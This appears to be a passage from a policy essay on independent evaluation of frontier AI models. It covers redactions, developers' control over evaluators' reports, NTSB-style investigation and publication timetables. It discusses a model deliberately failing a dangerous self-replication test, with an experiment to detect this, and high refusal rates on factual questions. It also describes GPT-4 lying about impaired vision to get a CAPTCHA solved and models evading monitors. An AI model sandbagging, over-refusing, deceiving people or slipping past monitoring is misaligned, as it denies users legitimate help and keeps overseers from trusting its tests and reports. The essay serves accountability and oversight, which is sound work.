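Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version of its Opus 4.6 report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and said the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions. Readers could therefore follow most of the dispute. METR also thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

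Outsiders could follow much less in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and list important evidence it could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't tell which they themselves would have preferred. METR's own researchers disagreed about some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

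Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That reason is serious, and stronger here than for most secrets, because faster progress was the danger under review. But a second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, could still read the evidence and say whether it agreed with METR.

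### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, relaxing some of the safeguards around them for the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

Some results favoured the competitor's models. Anthropic found that o3, a reasoning model, behaved as well as or better than the Claude models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers. Which company's models did better on that test depends on whether a user would prefer a refusal or a wrong answer.

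Rivals make useful critics because they understand the technology and have no reason to protect each other's products. But they may want to embarrass a competitor, or to avoid writing a harsh report in case they receive one in return. In the exchange, the companies chose their own tests, and no neutral body settled disagreements. They tested only the models, and neither company examined the other's argument that its models were safe enough to release or the internal evidence behind it.

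### One claim and three other explanations

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot install a copy of an AI system on a rented server and keep it running for a day without help. The model has failed in all 40 attempts. An appointed critic proposes three other explanations:

- The test is broken. Perhaps the server's memory is too small for anyone to succeed.
- The model had poor tools. A determined user would give it better ones.
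- The model was unwilling. It may have recognised a dangerous task and failed on purpose.

The developer and the critic agree on an experiment. Human experts will attempt the task under the original conditions. The model will try again with better tools. It will also try a harmless task with the same steps, installing a weather program and keeping it running, with the original tools. Before anyone runs the experiment, both sides register what each explanation predicts:

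| Explanation | Experts, original task | Model, original task, better tools | Model, harmless task, original tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Succeed | Fails | Fails |
| The test is broken | Fail | Fails | Fails |
| The tools were poor | Succeed | Succeeds | Fails |
| The model was unwilling | Succeed | Fails | Succeeds |

Every row is different, so the results can distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the experts succeed, the model with better tools fails in all 40 attempts, and it installs the weather program in 14 attempts out of 40. This pattern matches unwillingness. If the model were equally likely to succeed at the harmless task and the original dangerous one, which it failed 40 times, all 14 successes would fall on the harmless task less than once in 50,000 times. The developer could still report that its model did not do the dangerous task, but could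 no longer claim that it was unable to.

The experiment could still mislead if the model was both unwilling and badly equipped, because it would fail both new trials and seem to lack the ability. The evaluator should therefore also run the harmless task with better tools. If the model recognises what the harmless task is testing and fails that too, only deeper access, such as fine-tuning, might reveal the ability.

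Even if all 40 attempts failed, that would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%, so the developer should state that limit instead of writing "cannot".

### Cost, delay, theatre and alarm

Adversarial review uses the same scarce experts who run the tests. It also takes up the developer's time. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and Anthropic's staff had to answer. A full hearing for every minor update would be wasteful. A single critic could handle routine releases, reviewing only the claims the conclusion depends on. A second team or a panel could step in when that critic and the developer disagree about something that would change the decision.

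METR's 2025 review took about ten weeks and the Opus 4.6 review about four. The models were already public, so neither review delayed a release or could have prevented one. Starting earlier would help. Much of a safety argument concerns security, monitoring and staff procedures, which a critic can examine while the model is still in training. Only the claims that depend on the final test results have to wait.

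The charge that review is theatre is harder to answer, since the Nimrod had a safety case, an independent adviser and a meeting to approve the work. A review is more than theatre if it can change something, and readers can check whether it did if they see the original objections, the replies and the revisions. METR's paired reviews meet much of that standard. It also matters who can order a review, because if only management commissions critics, management can also decide when it has heard enough from them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

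Critics may exaggerate because finding nothing makes them look useless. They should get credit for corrections in either direction, and they should record forecasts that others can later check against events, as eventually happened with Team B's count of bombers. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic told METR about flaws in a test of how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR passed on this reassuring correction and became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

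## Who controls the published report

An evaluation that has withstood all criticism can still change at the end, when the developer reads the draft. Developers ask for several different powers over drafts, and contracts often group them under the word "review".

### Five powers over a draft

Suppose an evaluator's draft reads: "The monitor missed 18 of 200 attempts to copy a secret file, mostly on the build servers. Staff had known of the gap since March. This is a serious weakness."

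| Power | Fair use | How it can alter the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | The company proves that staff learned of the gap in May | It calls the word "serious" a factual error |
| Redaction | It removes "mostly on the build servers", which would help an attacker | It removes the sentence about what staff knew |
| Comment on tone | It points out that its own policy defines "serious" more narrowly | "Serious weakness" becomes "area for improvement" |
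| Approval of the text | It catches a secret that everyone else had overlooked | It withholds approval until the evaluator drops a sentence |
| Control of timing | It repairs the monitor before attackers read about it | The report appears after the release it could have influenced |

Factual correction is the safest of these powers because evidence can settle a dispute. Approval is the most dangerous because a company that can reject the whole report doesn't have to justify any particular change. The company may never need to reject a report, because evaluators can guess what it would object to and leave that out. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of Kalkar and colleagues' paper, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

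Redaction can mislead even when there is a good reason for every cut. Suppose there are ten equally sensitive pieces of evidence, five reassuring and five worrying. Each reassuring piece should double a reader's odds that a system is safe, and each worrying piece should halve them, so together they cancel out. If the developer removes four of the worrying pieces and one of the reassuring ones, readers see four reassuring pieces and one worrying one. Readers who think this is all the evidence will multiply the odds of safety by 2⁴/2, or 8, so someone who began at 50% will end at 89%. To notice the bias, somebody has to compare what the developer cut with what it left in.

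The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 gave it most of these powers. They required written approval and treated the outputs of unreleased models, including unreleased "versions and snapshots", as confidential. An evaluator who had tested an early copy, or one without safeguards, might therefore need permission to report the results even after the finished model came out. The terms were also confidential, so evaluators could not freely tell readers about the restrictions. One excerpt ended confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

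### What Anthropic and OpenAI sought in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Two people familiar with the talks said that the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

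Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship.

So by its own account, Anthropic wants the strongest of the five powers over the evaluators least able to resist it. New firms may well make more mistakes, but Anthropic could deal with those through factual correction. Faculty, which Anthropic had named as its first embedded evaluator, was still working out with Anthropic how to report its findings.

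OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. This is a real concession, but its value depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the definition is broad enough, a company can control much of a report without approving the full text.

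The account of the talks relies on anonymous sources, and neither company has published its drafts. Anthropic may have changed its position in those three days, or it may have offered different evaluators different terms all along. Anthropic's statement fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

### The evaluators' conditions and OpenAI's terms

Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

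The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has backed embedded assessment on such conditions. It had already issued AEF-1, a standard that evaluators can use to tell readers what terms they worked under. SecureBio used it to disclose its four days with Astra. Disclosure exposes bad terms but doesn't prevent an evaluator from accepting them.

OpenAI's November agreements provide actual terms to compare with the letter. The fullest published account is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

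| Condition in the letter | Terms of OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|
| Evaluators control their findings | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Broad access | Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI decides on each request for more |
| Protection from retaliation | Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a board committee, but its published terms include no promise about future access |
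| No other significant business | Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. If Transluce discovered something similar, it could tell the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted findings, but the public might hear nothing. OpenAI has a reason to keep unreleased products secret, but it could withhold a model's name and design and still let Transluce publish how the model behaved.

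The lack of protection from retaliation matters because Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027 and have not settled its details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while negotiating access for the second. But it has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

Apollo's terms are somewhat different. According to Zvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. But it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

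Employees can be wrong, so some corroboration is sensible, but this rule lets the company decide whether to confirm statements that may embarrass it. If an employee told Apollo that executives had ignored a warning, and no document recorded the conversation, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect this. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, Apollo might have needed permission to disclose these limits.

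Goodfire's arrangement is closer to consulting. It will publish what it learns, but ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by Zvi. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests some independence, but OpenAI's interest in buying it still creates the sort of relationship the open letter warned about.

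### How accident investigators use manufacturers' help

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, also needs help from the companies it investigates, because their engineers know the aircraft best. It invites organisations that can contribute technical knowledge to join an investigation as "parties". These usually include the manufacturer and the airline, and often the engine maker and the pilots' union. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them.

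Engineers from the parties work in groups on subjects such as the engines or the flight recorders, and an NTSB investigator leads each group. The engineers help collect the facts and check their group's notes for errors. The NTSB then excludes them from the analysis. Its own staff write the report, and its board members vote on the probable cause in public. A party that wants to argue for a different explanation can file a submission, which the NTSB places in the public file under the party's name.

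After a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, Boeing disputed that a fault in the aircraft had moved the rudder and suggested that the pilots might have moved it. Boeing's argument was public, but the company could not write it into the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash. In 1999, the NTSB concluded that the rudder had most likely moved the opposite way from the pilots' command because a valve had jammed.

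The NTSB also restricts what parties may say publicly during an investigation. In June 2024, Boeing gave reporters non-public details about the panel that had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In response, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation.

The party system has weaknesses too. In a 2000 study, RAND warned that the parties' interests could conflict with the investigation, especially in complex cases with large sums at stake, and recommended that the NTSB use independent experts more. A manufacturer's engineers can influence the analysis without seeing it, by affecting which facts the group collects.

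AI evaluators could adopt the separation between facts and analysis without any new law. The developer's engineers would check a factual section covering what the evaluator tested, which version of the model it used and what happened. The evaluator would write the conclusions without showing them to the developer for approval, and the developer could publish its own interpretation. By contrast, Wijk and colleagues changed the emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments.

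Other features would be harder to copy. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, so a company can't end an investigation by withdrawing its invitation. An air crash investigation also involves parties with opposing interests, and an airline has a strong reason to correct a manufacturer that blames the pilots. An AI evaluation usually involves only one developer. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, investigators could invite the victim as a second party, but a routine test before a release has no obvious second party.

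The law also protects participating companies by barring the NTSB's final report as evidence in civil suits for damages, though factual material may be admissible. Similar protection for AI evaluations might make developers more willing to share candid documents. But it would take evidence away from people harmed by a model, so lawmakers would have to limit it carefully.

### A timetable for publication

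A contract could give the developer time to protect real secrets without letting it delay the report indefinitely. One possible timetable would run for 20 working days:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends the factual section and supporting evidence to the developer, and lodges the complete draft with a neutral referee |
| 2 | The developer gets the conclusions, to check only for confidential information |
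| 10 | The developer sends its factual corrections with evidence, and its requested redactions with a reason for each |
| 13 | The evaluator decides on the corrections and sends disputed redactions to the referee |
| 18 | The referee rules |
| 20 | The evaluator publishes the report, together with the developer's reply and any dissents |

If the developer misses a deadline, the process continues without it. Comments on tone go into the developer's reply, where readers can see them.

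When a developer asks for a change to the report, it should name the harm it expects and explain why a smaller change would not prevent it, such as replacing an exact figure with a range, paraphrasing a transcript or delaying one paragraph until engineers have fixed a fault. A reason such as "intellectual property" is too vague to test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators aim for maximum transparency by default and give other evaluators enough information to repeat their work where feasible.

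The referee could be a retired judge or a technical expert whom both sides accept before the evaluation starts. Judges do something similar when they read disputed documents in private before deciding whether to release them. The referee should see the favourable passages as well, to catch the kind of lopsided redaction that turned even odds into eight to one. Developers may object to another outsider seeing their secrets, but the referee could read the draft on the company's premises and would handle far less material than the evaluators did.

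Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control and to state whether any redactions are material to their conclusions. As in Apollo's agreement, that statement needs to cover both whether the conclusion still holds and whether readers can still check it, because a redaction may leave a conclusion intact but remove the evidence for it. The evaluator could use fixed wording, such as "our conclusion stands, but readers can't verify it from the published evidence", to avoid revealing what was redacted.

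International rules for air accidents offer a model for handling the developer's reply. The investigating country sends its draft report to the other countries involved and allows 60 days for comments. It must then either revise the report to include the substance of any comments or, if the other country wishes, attach them. Ethiopia's investigators did not attach the latest version of the American comments to their report on the second 737 MAX crash, so the NTSB published the comments on its own website. People who read only the Ethiopian report could have missed them, so the developer's reply belongs in the same document as the evaluator's findings.

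The report should also include disagreements within the evaluation team. NTSB board members can attach statements explaining why they disagree with the majority. An AI report could similarly record that two of five evaluators thought the model more dangerous than the main text suggests, and give their reasons.

The developer's obligations should continue after its reply. Charnock and colleagues propose a follow-up report in which the company says which recommendations it will adopt, sets out a plan and later describes its progress. A company that called a finding unfair would still have to say what it intended to do about it.

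### Urgent findings and time to repair

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessments is time to fix problems that assessors find before the findings are published. Security researchers already give software makers time for this. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the limit is usually seven days.

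A fixed limit on delay gives the company time to make repairs without letting it postpone bad news indefinitely. But a delay makes sense only for information that would help attackers. A finding that staff ignored alarms doesn't show anyone how to break in, so if the company needs weeks to fix a technical flaw, the evaluator can publish that finding and hold back the technical details.

The people deciding whether to release the model also can't wait 90 days, so evaluators need a separate way to warn them. Transluce can raise concerns directly with the Safety and Security Committee if OpenAI's staff and executives don't resolve them. The committee is better placed than a product manager to delay a release, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

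Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator go to the board first, and to a government only if the company fails to act. This order works for a weakness that could cause harm in future, but it is too slow if agents are attacking another company's servers now. In an emergency, the evaluator should be able to alert the board and the regulator at the same time, and give the victim enough information to defend itself.

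Before they find anything, evaluators need written permission to warn regulators and victims. OpenAI's 2025 excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, but include no exception for voluntary warnings to either group. Without one, an evaluator who discovered an attack might have to consult a lawyer before telling the target.

### What the system card leaves out

Most people will never read the evaluator's report, only the summary in the developer's system card.

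OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, covered the tests by ARC Evals, now METR. It said that preliminary tests had found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating itself and gathering resources on its own. It listed some of the tasks, such as setting up a language model on a new server, and described how the model had persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have impaired vision.

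ARC Evals published its own account a few days later, which also covered Claude. It agreed that the models could not carry out the whole process. But it added that they had fully or mostly completed many of the subtasks, and that it was no longer obvious that more capable systems would fail.

An official who read only the system card would have learned that GPT-4 failed, but not how many of the steps it could already manage, which matters to anyone planning for the next model. The card did include the alarming story about the worker and a warning that a reliable judgement would require tests of the final version and further fine-tuning. But ARC Evals had no right to share its findings outside the companies, so OpenAI could have left readers with only the card.

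Developers could prevent this by printing the evaluator's own short summary, unedited, beside their interpretation. The summary should say which version the evaluator tested and what the evaluator could not examine. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the system, uses and conditions that the evaluator assessed. Under that rule, a developer could write that an outside group had tested its model's knowledge of biology, but not that the model was "independently verified".

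### Whether evaluations mainly lend companies credibility

Some critics think the problem goes beyond wording, because a company gains trust from the mere presence of outsiders, whatever they find, and then cites that presence to resist stronger oversight. OpenAI's statements give this view some support. The company said that its November pilots help it meet its commitments under the White House Accord, and after California sued, it cited METR and Redwood's report as evidence of its openness. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluations on the companies' terms could become normal and that evaluators would end up serving developers more than the public.

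According to Zvi, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed say that the pilots' structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised employee-like access. All three are in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support much of what they say about access.

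Zvi replies that he is glad to have "these somethings rather than nothing". He agrees with Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, that the pilots are reasonable if they lead to broader ones. The pilots can also be useful when the public learns little from them. When METR's researcher found holes in Anthropic's monitoring, the company could fix them whether or not anyone trusted it more as a result.

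In the persuasion model described earlier, the developer's weak test did not make the official's decisions any worse than they would have been with no test, because she knew exactly how weak it was. Partial scrutiny does harm when people overestimate what it covered, or when a government accepts it in place of something better.

There is not yet much evidence that governments are doing so. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its four assessors, and Illinois had already made yearly audits compulsory from 2028. Transluce states in its announcement that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of oversight. But because the pilots are the only working example, legislators may copy their terms into law, including the ban on publishing results about internal models.

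Evaluators can formally decline to give an opinion, as financial auditors can, which makes it harder for companies to use their names as an endorsement. Apollo could do this if the limits OpenAI sets leave it unable to judge whether models act against users. OpenAI could then say that Apollo had spent four months on site, but not that Apollo had found its models safe.
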